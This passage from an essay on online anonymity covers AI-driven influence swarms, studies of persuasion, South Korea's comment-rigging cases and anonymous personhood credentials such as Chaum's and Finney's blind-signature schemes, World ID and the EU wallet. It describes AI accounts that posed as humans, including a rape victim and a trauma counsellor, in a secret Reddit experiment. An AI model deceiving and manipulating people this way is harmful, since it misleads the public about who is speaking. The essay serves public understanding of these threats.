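Identities are easy to create, but this is a weaker argument against anonymity than it seems. The trusted authority that Douceur's result calls for has to know that two accounts belong to different people, but it does not have to know who they are. Finney made the same point to Detweiler in 1993, when he sketched a credential for proving that one is a person. Moreover, a Sybil attack is useful only where accounts are counted, as in an online poll, a list of trending topics or a "like" button. Miller, who said he often did not look at who had sent a message, would have been hard to influence this way. Few people read social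 media like that, since the platforms sort posts by popularity before anyone sees them.

### Swarms, and the operations found so far

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) describes how cheap personas might lead to malicious swarms, which it defines as sets of AI-controlled agents that have lasting identities and memories, pursue shared goals while varying their tone, adapt as people respond, need little human supervision, and can work across several platforms. Its 22 authors include the journalist Maria Ressa and Taiwan's former digital minister, Audrey Tang.

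Operators of older fake networks pasted the same text into hundreds of accounts, often within the same few minutes, and detection software looked for similarity that independent people would be unlikely to produce. AI agents that each write in their own style and at their own hours show less of this similarity. Schroeder and colleagues expect swarms of such agents to map a community, join it, test thousands of versions of a message and stay for months, so that newcomers see what looks like agreement among unconnected people. They also expect swarms to harass journalists and dissidents with abuse that appears spontaneous. They point to a pro-Kremlin network that already copies articles across hundreds of websites with few human visitors, apparently so that AI companies will collect them as training data.

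Most of this is forecast, as Schroeder and colleagues partly acknowledge by separating documented trends from projections. But AI writing is already good enough for fake influence. From late 2024, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. The accounts posted well over a thousand comments in about four months and collected more than 100 of the marks that users award for a changed view. Some posed as a rape victim or a trauma counsellor. The forum's moderators found out about the experiment because the researchers told them.

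The influence operations that investigators have caught resemble staffed offices with good software. OpenAI's February 2026 update, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models*, describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who had ChatGPT edit status reports on what the user called "cyber special operations". The reports referred to at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts on scores of platforms. The operators' tactics included posting in bulk, forging documents, filing false complaints to get dissidents' accounts removed, and impersonating American officials to frighten critics. ChatGPT refused to help plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister, but the reports suggest that the operators went ahead without it.

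In August 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) described a smaller and odder Russian operation involving the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts based in Israel. The institute's website ranked countries by "sovereignty" in a way that flattered Russia. OpenAI checked 36 articles credited to its experts and found that 34 were copied from work published elsewhere. One of the copies appeared under the name of an Australian professor of food science, whom the site presented as a migration specialist. People in Russia used ChatGPT to write posts promoting the site, some of which were published through accounts that looked like those of ordinary readers. Most of the posts got few views, although the operation's Telegram channels typically had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each.

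OpenAI's 2025 reports also include comment spam apparently from the Philippines and covert efforts possibly linked to Russia and Iran. A June 2026 report describes invented Chinese immigrants in the United States who encouraged an influencer to keep criticising the country. The Chinese staff also ran models on their own computers, so the best-hidden operations are probably missing from this list. Even so, the known cases show that AI has made the posts very easy to write, but finding readers remains difficult. In one case OpenAI compared posts generated in the same batch and found that some had tens of thousands of views and others almost none. The posting account's popularity seemed to matter much more than the text.

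### Does a false crowd change minds?

Language models are persuasive in conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people in Britain. In the first, people rated a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI, and rated it again. Champion debaters, who had researched the issues and could win bonuses of up to £1,000, moved opinion 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did. AI moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In another experiment, AI raised more than three times as much for charity as professional canvassers did.

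The AI's advantage over the debaters came largely from the length and speed of its replies. The debaters wrote about 54 words per reply and took a minute and a half, while the AI wrote 294 words almost at once. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. An AI posing as an ordinary person has to accept roughly those limits, because few people answer a stranger's comment with 300 well-sourced words in under a second. It would lose much of its advantage in each conversation, but it could still hold thousands of conversations at the level of a champion debater.

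In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested whether a chatbot could change the views of people who had not asked for a debate. They built a chatbot and gave 3,160 American voters four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, it covertly argued against some users' views on a universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, raising the subject only when it fit naturally into a conversation. Other users had an ordinary chatbot throughout, and some of them had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end.

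On a question about paying everyone $1,500 a month, eight weeks of covert persuasion raised support for the side the chatbot argued by about 1 percentage point, with a margin of error from a 1.6-point fall to a 3.7-point rise. One open conversation moved support by 21 points. On a broader measure using three questions, the open conversation was about ten times as effective as the covert persuasion.

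Much of the difference arose because the chatbot had few chances to raise the subject. After five weeks only a third of the targeted users had encountered it, so the researchers added an economic news story and suggested topics to the app. Even then, 40% never encountered it. But this does not explain the whole difference, because users whose habits gave the chatbot more openings heard the argument more than twice as often and were no more persuaded. Passing remarks seem to persuade people less than a full argument does. Users also rated the covert chatbot as somewhat more biased and were less willing to recommend it.

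This result is reassuring about chatbot companies, but it is weaker evidence about fake crowds. A chatbot mostly discusses the economy when its user brings it up, whereas a fake account can post about it all day. A chatbot is also a single voice, so the experiment did not test whether people yield to apparent agreement among many people. Even a small effect may matter, since 1 point is enough to decide a close election.

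Studies of real operations are mostly consistent with Velez and colleagues' experiment. Before the 2016 American election, the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company, ran Twitter accounts that posed as Americans. Gregory Eady and colleagues (2023) matched American Twitter users' survey answers to what had appeared in their feeds. According to Schroeder and colleagues' summary, 1% of users received 70% of the exposure, and there was no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. Christopher Bail and colleagues (2020) followed 1,239 Republicans and Democrats on Twitter in late 2017 and likewise found no sign that contact with the agency's accounts changed their politics. Those who had contact tended to be strong partisans already, so their views had little room to change. Neither study could rule out small effects, or effects on people who saw the material second-hand.

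There is better evidence that fake popularity influences people than that fake arguments do. Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor (2013) ran an experiment on a news site where readers voted on one another's comments. They randomly gave some of about 100,000 new comments a single fake vote. A fake upvote raised a comment's final score by 25% on average, while readers tended to correct fake downvotes. Judging a comment more kindly is a much smaller change than voting differently in an election, but it decides which comments the next reader sees first.

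A false crowd can also do harm without persuading anybody. Schroeder and colleagues fear that people who know about swarms will start to doubt everyone, call real opponents bots, and withdraw into private groups. Detweiler had a similar experience in 1993, although the crowd he feared had probably never existed. He wrote that he dreaded reading his email and no longer knew whether his online friends were real.

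### Would identity checks stop it?

South Korea offers a good test because its biggest comment-rigging scandal used real people's accounts. Kim Dong-won, a political blogger known as Druking, led a group that supported Moon Jae-in before the 2017 presidential election. The group used a program called King Crab to vote automatically on comments on Naver news stories and push the ones it favoured to the top. According to the special prosecutor, King Crab sent 88.4 million click signals to about 1.19 million comments between December 2016 and February 2018, or roughly 74 per comment.

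The group did this with only about 2,300 Naver accounts, largely supplied by its own members. The real-name law had ended in 2012, but Naver still had people confirm a phone number, and South Korean phone companies register their customers. One number could open up to three accounts. The accounts could pass an identity check because they belonged to real people who had lent them willingly. A law requiring everyone who voted on comments to register would not have caught any of them at sign-up.

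Druking's scheme was exposed in 2018, after he had turned on the government and the ruling party had complained about hostile comments without knowing who was responsible. Oh and Jo's *Core Pro-Moon Figure Kim Kyung-soo Guilty Confirmed* reports that the Supreme Court concluded in July 2021 that Kim Kyung-soo, a close ally of President Moon, had conspired with Druking. Kim denied attending a demonstration of King Crab in November 2016, but Naver's log records matched Druking's account of it. Stored records therefore helped to hold a powerful man to account, which is a reason to keep some. But these records showed what the program had done, and investigators could have used them without every other commenter's name.

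Rate limits would have hampered the scheme more than real-name rules. The figures imply that each account cast about 90 votes a day for 14 months, far more than an ordinary reader would. In April 2018 Naver capped each account at 50 votes a day. If that cap had applied from the start, the same accounts could have cast at most a little over half as many votes.

Druking was a private operator with a limited number of friends to draw on, but the state had done something similar while the real-name law was still in force. In 2017 an internal inquiry at the National Intelligence Service, the country's spy agency, found that between 2009 and 2012 it had run as many as 30 teams, with up to 3,500 outsiders, to post in support of the government. Registration did not deter them because the authority that could have asked websites for their names was on their side.

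People without a spy agency or organized fans can buy accounts. In December 2025 researchers at the University of Cambridge published an index of prices for text-message verification codes, which let a buyer open an account with somebody else's phone number. The average price was about $0.26 for an American number, $0.10 for a British one and $4.93 for a Japanese one. Ten thousand accounts would cost around $2,600 with American numbers and $49,000 with Japanese ones. Japan requires identification to buy a SIM card, which probably explains part of the difference and suggests that identity rules raise the cost. But Russia requires identification too, and a Russian number cost about $0.08. Such rules seem to work only as well as they are enforced, and even $49,000 is a small sum for a government.

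Some campaigns no longer need fake accounts. Kunst, Bierwiaczonek and colleagues (2026), in *Puppets or partners?*, call the newer method "cyborg propaganda". For example, a campaign's app alerts supporters that the argument over a tax bill is going badly, and AI writes each of them a different post that fits their background and usual style. Each supporter approves the post with a couple of taps, and thousands of real people appear to have independently formed the same opinion that afternoon. Kunst and colleagues report that LogiVote, a platform that writes unique comments for users to post, has confirmed clients in Israel, Georgia and Portugal.

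Every account in such a campaign could carry a verified legal name. The campaign would then comply with even the strictest real-name rule, and the names would make its posts more convincing. Kunst and colleagues see a case for these tools, since they could let ordinary people match the reach of the rich and well connected, much as a union does. But readers are not told that one office sent out the message. The researchers therefore want the law to treat the companies that run such apps like political committees, which have to disclose who is behind them, a remedy that would also have suited the Armstrong Williams case.

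The premise about cost therefore holds for the cheapest operations, such as comment spam, but not for those with money or loyal followers. Real-name rules also burden dissidents more than manipulators. A buyer of fake accounts pays a few dollars more for each one, while Program Think would have had to put his name on file with the government he was criticising. Schroeder and colleagues similarly think real-identity policies may deter bots but endanger dissidents and whistleblowers, and they prefer verification that still lets people post anonymously. Such verification would deal with the spam without creating a list of names, but it would not stop Druking's volunteers.

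### Showing an account's country

A milder measure is to show where an account is based without identifying its owner. X began doing this in November 2025, and within days users were using the feature to embarrass one another. A popular account devoted to Donald Trump's movement, with more than 390,000 followers, was in Eastern Europe, and an Ivanka Trump fan account with about a million was in Nigeria. Many owners of such accounts were probably after advertising money and did not care who governed the United States, but American readers were still entitled to know that they were not hearing from fellow voters.

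A location label works better than a demand for names because it directly exposes deceit about where an account is based. One of the Telegram channels in the Burke Institute network posed as an American outlet, and a label reading "Russia" would have exposed the pretense. But labels based on network addresses are easy to evade. The channel's operators already used VPNs, services that make a connection appear to come from another country, because OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in Russia. Travel and VPNs can also cause honest people to be mislabeled, and X acknowledged that some of its labels were wrong. Location labels also do nothing about domestic deceit, as in the cases of Druking, the spy agency and Williams.

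Showing users' locations also makes anonymous speakers easier to identify. Since 2022, Chinese platforms have displayed the province of users inside China and the country of those abroad, and users cannot turn this off. The label narrows a critic in the United States to one of more than 300 million people, but a critic in Iceland to one of about 400,000, and of far fewer if they write in Uyghur.

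## Proving one is a person without giving a name

A location label gives readers one fact about a writer, but it also helps anyone trying to identify the writer. In the 1980s Chaum designed a way for a writer to prove a single fact, such as being over 18 or having no other account on the site, without revealing anything else.

An anonymous proof of personhood would fill a gap in the cypherpunks' fifth premise, that others can hold a person to account without knowing their legal name. May relied on deposits and Finney on reputation, but neither is very effective against a banned user who returns under a new identity. A credential that each person can get only once would make bans enforceable. Such a credential is difficult to issue without creating another list of names.

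### Chaum's envelopes

In *Blind Signatures for Untraceable Payments* (1983), Chaum presented the blind signature as a tool for digital money. In *Security Without Identification* (1985), he extended it to credentials. Each person would use a different pseudonym with each organisation, and a pocket computer that they owned and controlled would keep track of the pseudonyms.

Chaum explained the blind signature with an envelope lined with carbon paper. Someone seals a slip of paper inside, and the signer stamps the outside without opening it. The carbon copies the stamp onto the slip, so the owner gets a signed slip that the signer has never seen.

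For credentials, the envelope has a window. Suppose a driver wants to show a car-hire firm that she has a licence. She writes all her pseudonyms on one slip, each in a zone reserved for one organisation. The envelope she gives the licensing office has a window over that office's zone, so the office sees only the pseudonym she uses there. The office stamps a repeating pattern across the whole envelope, which marks the slip inside. She then moves the slip to a new envelope with a window over the hire firm's zone. The firm sees its own pseudonym for her beside part of the licence pattern, and learns nothing about the pseudonym she uses at the licensing office.

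To stop people from cheating by filling in two slips, Chaum proposed an "is-a-person" organisation that would sign one slip per person, after taking a thumbprint and checking that it was not already on file. Other organisations would accept only slips with its signature. He thought collecting the prints posed little danger because the organisation could not link a print to anything else.

He also worked out how to punish people who broke the rules. A credit agency gives a customer a credential, a slip worth $100 of credit. The shop that accepts it fastens a padlock to the slip and hands over the key when the customer pays. The customer returns the unlocked slip to the agency, which learns that the debt is settled but not which shop was involved. Someone who never pays gets no more credit. This scheme lets a stranger borrow, whereas May's chart depended on money paid in advance.

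Chaum wanted to extend this to other abuse. Organisations would regularly issue "no serious abuse" credentials, and every member organisation might refuse to deal with a person who lacked one, though he wanted to leave time for appeals first. Still, one organisation's complaint could shut a person out of many others, which is close to what critics fear from China's network ID.

The system protects individuals' privacy more strongly than it protects organisations against forgery. Someone might one day break the codes that organisations rely on and could then forge credentials. But the blinding does not depend on a calculation being hard, so no amount of computing power would let organisations link a person's pseudonyms from the signatures.

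### Finney's thumbprint, with small numbers

In *Is-A-Person Credentials* (26 August 1993), Finney turned the is-a-person idea into a procedure. He was answering people who, like Detweiler, complained that nothing could stop one person from using many names on the net.

The user first creates a pair of keys and hashes the public key with a one-way function, which is easy to compute and practically impossible to reverse. The user then multiplies the hashed key by the cube of a secret blinding number, takes the product to a credential agency and gives a thumbprint. If the agency has not seen the print before, it signs the product. At home, the user divides out the blinding number and has a certificate.

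In the example below, the agency's modulus is 33, so every calculation keeps only the remainder after dividing by 33. The agency publishes the exponent 3 and keeps the exponent 7 secret. Raising a number to one of these powers and then the other returns the original number. For instance, 2 cubed is 8, and 8 to the seventh power leaves 2 again. The user's hashed key is 5 and the blinding number is 2.

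| Step | Calculation | Remainder | Who sees it at this point |
|---|---|---|---|
| User blinds the hashed key | 5 × 2³ = 40 | 7 | User and agency |
| Agency checks the thumbprint and signs | 7⁷ = 823,543 | 28 | User and agency |
| User removes the blinding number | 28 ÷ 2 | 14 | User only |
| Anyone checks the certificate | 14³ = 2,744 | 5 | Everyone |

The division works because raising to the seventh power turned 2³ back into 2, so 28 is twice the agency's signature on 5.

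The agency saw 7 and 28 during the visit, but never 5 or 14. Once the user publishes the key and the certificate, the agency can read both, but it cannot match them to anyone's thumb. A different visitor with a hashed key of 10 and a blinding number of 16 would also have handed over a 7. For any usable hashed key, exactly one blinding number produces 7, so the agency's file fits every certificate equally well.

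A modulus of 33 is too small to use in practice, because anyone can see that it is 3 times 11 and work out the secret exponent. A real modulus has hundreds of digits. The scheme also needs the one-way function, because otherwise a forger could pick any number as a signature, cube it, and present the result as a signed key. The forger must instead find a key that hashes to that result.

Finney called the certified key a "True Name", but it did not have to be the user's legal name. Someone could always post as John Q. Public, as long as they did not use a second certified name. People could use as many uncertified names as they liked, and forums could decide whether to admit those names. The agency could even write down each visitor's name and address without being able to connect them with any posts.

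The scheme has a weakness, since each person has only one certified key and uses it everywhere. Anyone who saw the same key in a political forum and in a support group for alcoholics would know that one person belonged to both. Chaum's slips had avoided this by using a separate pseudonym for each organisation, and recent designs do the same.

### One account per site

Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) revived the idea as a defence against AI in *Personhood credentials*, whose 32 authors came from OpenAI, Microsoft, several universities and elsewhere. A personhood credential is a digital proof that its holder is a distinct human being, without revealing who. Adler and colleagues think AI systems can't turn up somewhere in person or forge modern cryptography, and their proposal relies on both limits.

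A personhood credential system must meet two requirements. The issuer gives each person at most one credential, and nobody can trace or link its uses, even if the issuer and the sites that accept it pool everything they know.

*Does digital ID have risks even if it's ZK-wrapped?* (2025), by Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin, explains how current systems try to limit each person to one account without requiring a name. The user's phone holds a secret number, and a public registry holds a hash of that number, which the issuer adds after checking that the person has not already registered. When the user joins a site, the phone hashes the secret together with the site's name to produce the user's ID there. A forum might get K41 and a dating site 9TX. The same secret always gives K41 at the forum, so the forum can detect a second account. Neither site can calculate the other's ID, because nobody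 can recover the secret from the hash.

The forum still needs to know that K41 comes from somebody in the registry. The phone shows this with a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For example, a woman can prove to a colour-blind friend that two balls have different colours. He hides them behind his back, swaps them or not, then shows them again and asks whether he swapped them. If she were guessing, her chance of being right twenty times in a row would be about one in a million. He learns that the colours differ, but not which colour each ball is. In the same way, the forum learns that K41 belongs to someone in the registry, but not to whom.

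This gives the fifth premise better support than anything on May's chart, at least for one kind of accountability. If a forum bans K41, that person cannot return under a new nickname, and the forum never learns who they are. According to Adler and colleagues, nearly 18 million bot-generated comments compromised an American public consultation on internet regulation in 2017. Limiting each credential to one comment would have made that much harder.

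A site can ban someone without knowing their name, but a ban does not help a victim who has already lost money or received a death threat. Adler and colleagues acknowledge that suing the person responsible depends on being able to identify them, which a personhood credential alone does not make possible. A court or the police will usually need a name.

Lasting bans can also be too harsh. Adler and colleagues note that someone who breaks a rule by accident could lose access just as a persistent abuser would. At present, a user banned by mistake can open another account.

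### What people can use in late 2026

The largest public project is the European Union's identity wallet, an app that holds digital versions of documents such as an identity card or driving licence. Every member state had until 24 December 2026 to offer one. By mid-September only three of the 27 had done so, according to Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026). *Europe's digital ID wallets move from pilots to public rollout* (Liang, 2026) reports that Romania launched its wallet around the start of that month.

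In Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026), a Latvian official said practically no country would meet the deadline. The Commission had not finished the certification requirements.

The wallet is optional, but that may matter less over time. *EU Commission proposes broad scope for tiered age assurance* (Burt, 2026) describes a proposed law that would extend age checks to social media, app stores, games and AI services, with wallets as the long-term method. In *Credentials Without Identity* (1995), May imagined libraries checking ages by 2005, as bars do, and the proposal goes some way towards that.

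Until the wallets are ready, the Commission offers a separate app for proving age. The user shows an identity document or similar evidence once, and the app receives a batch of single-use tokens certifying that the holder is over 18. A site receives one token but not the user's name. Because each token works only once, two sites cannot compare tokens to find a shared visitor.

The app is less private than Finney's scheme because the issuer can see the tokens it signs. If the issuer and a site both kept copies, they could match them and identify the visitor. The first version, in 2025, left zero-knowledge proofs for later. Cryptographers had warned the Commission in 2024 that the wallet's ordinary signatures had the same weakness. EU law forbids issuers to track how people use their wallets, but this protects people less than making the records impossible to match. Digital rights groups warned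 in Euronews' *One wallet, 27 systems* (2026) that the safeguards were not ready and that the wallet could make Europeans easier to track.

In April 2026, soon after the Commission declared the app technically ready, a security consultant reported bypassing its PIN in about two minutes. The flaw mattered more for the age check than for privacy, since a teenager who got hold of a parent's phone could have used the parent's tokens.

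The best-known private system is World ID, formerly Worldcoin, whose founders include Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. A device called the Orb photographs a person's irises and converts the pattern into a code. If the code is new, the system adds the person's hash to the registry. Worldcoin announced six million sign-ups in July 2024, according to Adler and colleagues. Buterin put the number at more than ten million in June 2025, or about one person in 800 worldwide.

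The World Foundation raised $52 million in July 2026 to expand World's ID on Zoom, Tinder and Docusign, according to Dina (2026) in *World Foundation raises $52 million in token sale to scale proof-of-human infrastructure*. Singal (2026) reported in *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* that World began offering proof-of-human checks to banks and for AI agents in October. People in more than 150 countries can now download the app, but they must still visit an Orb for full proof of being human, according to EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries*.

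Some regulators have restricted the project. Spain ordered a temporary stop to the scans in 2024. In January 2025 Brazil barred the project from paying people for them, because money can undermine free consent, and in May 2025 a Kenyan court ordered it to delete the data it had collected there. Some governments have since lifted their restrictions. The company behind the project cut jobs in June 2026 (TechSpot, *Sam Altman's other startup is laying off workers*, 2026). Sites that depend on a single private issuer have to consider what they would do if it closed.

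| System | What the issuer checks | What a site sees | Could issuer and site identify the user by comparing records? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finney's 1993 scheme | Thumbprint | One key, the same everywhere | No |
| EU age-proof app, first version | Identity document or similar | A single-use token | Yes, if both kept copies |
| World ID | Irises | A different ID for each site | Not from the ID |
| China's network ID | Identity card and face | Usually the result of a check | Yes |

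Even in the private designs, comparing records can identify people who use a credential soon after it is issued. If an agency signs one credential at 10:02 and someone joins a small forum with a new credential at 10:03, the times can link the two records without anyone breaking the cryptography. Chaum saw the same problem with payments and had people hold their digital notes for a while before spending them. Software can add a delay, but many users will want to join immediately.

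### Borrowed, stolen and refused credentials

A credential shows that a person once signed up, but someone else may be using it now. Chaum accepted that no system could stop people from obtaining something legitimately and passing it on. In 2023, traders in China were reportedly selling World IDs from countries such as Cambodia and Kenya for $30 or less. At $30 each, 10,000 IDs would cost $300,000, compared with about $2,600 for the same number of accounts opened with American phone numbers.

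That would stop most spammers, though not a government. Adler and colleagues want credentials to expire, or issuers to check regularly that the original holder still has them. They also want each site to limit what one credential can do, so that a rented one gives the renter one account rather than thousands.

Theft is harder to deal with, because the victim loses access too. If lost credentials are easy to replace, cheats will report theirs lost and collect a second, but if they are hard to replace, someone who loses a phone could be locked out of their bank.

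Some people cannot get a credential. Around 850 million people have no official identity document, according to Adler and colleagues, and refugees often lose theirs. Iris scans require no documents but exclude some people with damaged eyes. The usual answer is to accept several kinds of proof. One is for existing members to vouch for new ones, as in Proof of Humanity, which had about 17,000 members in 2022.

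Sites could also keep the credential optional, but readers may then assume that anyone without one is a bot, and the people most likely to go without one include dissidents who do not trust any issuer.

A hostile government might refuse credentials to its critics. Adler and colleagues therefore propose several issuers, each giving one credential per person, so that someone turned down by the state could go to a charity or a company. With five issuers, a manipulator could have at most five accounts on a site without borrowing other people's credentials, which is an acceptable drawback given the choice people gain. But sites decide which issuers they accept, and a site under the same government's control could accept only the state's. Short expiry dates help against theft but also give an issuer frequent chances to refuse a renewal.

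Issuers can also cheat by creating too many credentials. Buterin imagines a hostile intelligence agency printing millions of fake identities. Privacy makes this harder to detect, since an auditor cannot trace a credential back to a living person. Anyone can count the entries in a public registry, and would notice if a country of five million people had eight million credentials, but probably not if it had 100,000 too many. For South Korea's spy agency, which recruited thousands of outsiders to post for it, using fake credentials would have been much cheaper.

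### The fingerprint database

By October 1996 Finney had doubts about his own scheme. In a message that May quoted, he wrote that it was hard to sell something as a privacy enhancement when its first step was to fingerprint the whole country. He imagined the sales pitch as "But we're not saving your names, honest!"

May agreed. He thought it was "potentially very dangerous" to start with a comprehensive database of legal names and fingerprints and bind them to is-a-person credentials. He did not want to pay for the infrastructure, and he thought making the credential compulsory would defeat the purpose of letting people agree on their own terms.

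Chaum answered that the agency could not link prints to anything. The toy example shows why this is true of posts, but May was worried about the file of prints. Police could search it for a print found on a leaflet, even though the agency had collected the prints only to count people. If the agency had also recorded names, which Finney had thought harmless, the search would identify a suspect.

World says that it splits each iris code among separate organisations so that none of them can read it alone. This is safer than keeping a file of thumbprints. But any system that limits people to one credential must be able to check whether a given eye or thumb has already been enrolled, and an official might want to run that check on a particular person. The result would show whether the person had enrolled, but not what they had written.

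An issuer that relies on passports does not need to create a new biometric file, because the state already has one. This is probably the better choice for a country with a passport system, though it leaves the state to decide who counts as a person.

### When one person gets only one identity

Buterin argues that limiting each person to one identity could leave people with less privacy than they have now, even if the cryptography works perfectly, nobody steals anything and the issuer is honest.

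Most people who use a pseudonym also have an ordinary account, and they need both. Gilmore's gay writer, for example, might want to post on the same local site under a pen name and his own name. Today he can open two accounts, but if the site allowed only one per credential, he would have to choose, and using his own name would mean losing the pen name. Buterin estimates that an ordinary person can now get about five Google accounts without much trouble.

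World ID lets a site give the same person unlinked IDs for different actions, and Adler and colleagues point out that a site could allow three unlinked accounts per credential. But Buterin expects most companies to choose a single permanent ID per person, because it is convenient and suits their business. He is probably right, since advertisers pay for profiles and few users would know to ask for anything else. Adler and colleagues leave open whether some uses justify a right to several verified accounts.

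In *A Decentralised Digital Identity Architecture*, Goodell and Aste (2019) consider multiple unlinkable identities an essential right, and argue that if someone can prove a link between two records, somebody else can force its discovery. In the systems Buterin describes, the phone calculates every ID from one secret, so anyone who makes the user hand over that secret can calculate the user's ID on every site. By contrast, a person with five unconnected accounts can admit to two and hope the others stay hidden.

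Buterin points out that the United States has begun to require some visa applicants to make their social media accounts public, and that an employer could demand the same. One defence is for the phone and the site to calculate the user's ID together, so that the user cannot prove the ID is theirs without the site's help. This makes coercion harder, but a government could still order the site to help.

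Buterin does not reject credentials. Charging for accounts, which he describes as a common proposal among purist cypherpunks, favours the rich. He would rather make each additional identity more expensive than the last, so that *N* identities cost *N*² units. If a unit were $0.26, the price of an American phone verification, three identities would cost $2.34, which few people would mind, and 10,000 would cost $26 million.

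A seller can charge this way only if it recognises returning customers, and the manipulator will send 10,000 different people, or pose as them. Buterin admits that the ideal is hard to achieve, and thinks the best practical approximation is many kinds of identity, none of them dominant. A person might have a passport, a few email accounts and some friends who will vouch for them. Each extra kind takes more effort to get, and nobody can demand the full set because nobody knows what it contains.

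This protection disappears if nearly everyone uses one kind of ID, since sites can then insist on it. The most widely adopted project is therefore the most dangerous, however good its cryptography. This is a problem for the EU wallet, which every member state must offer and which the proposed age rules would make useful on much of the internet. The simplest remedy is a law requiring sites to accept several kinds of proof, including some not issued by a government.

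### The writing is still there

A credential protects its holder only against being traced through the credential. Adler and colleagues say it does not stop sites from tracking people by other means, such as their browser settings.

It also does not stop the text from revealing who wrote it. Buterin notes that 33 bits of information are enough to single out one person in the world, because 33 yes-or-no answers can distinguish about 8.6 billion people. Word choice, topics and posting times all supply some of those bits. He has published anonymously by writing in another language and translating the result with a model on his own computer, but he does not want one mistake to end somebody's pseudonymity.

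Limiting people to one account may even help an attacker. If someone splits 32 comments evenly across four accounts, an attacker studying one account has eight comments to work with. If the same person has only one account, the attacker has all 32. In the Reddit experiment that Ma and colleagues cite, extra comments made the right author far easier to find. Finney's John Q. Public could prove to the whole forum that he was one real person without the agency ever learning which key was his, but a model that had read his other posts might still name him.
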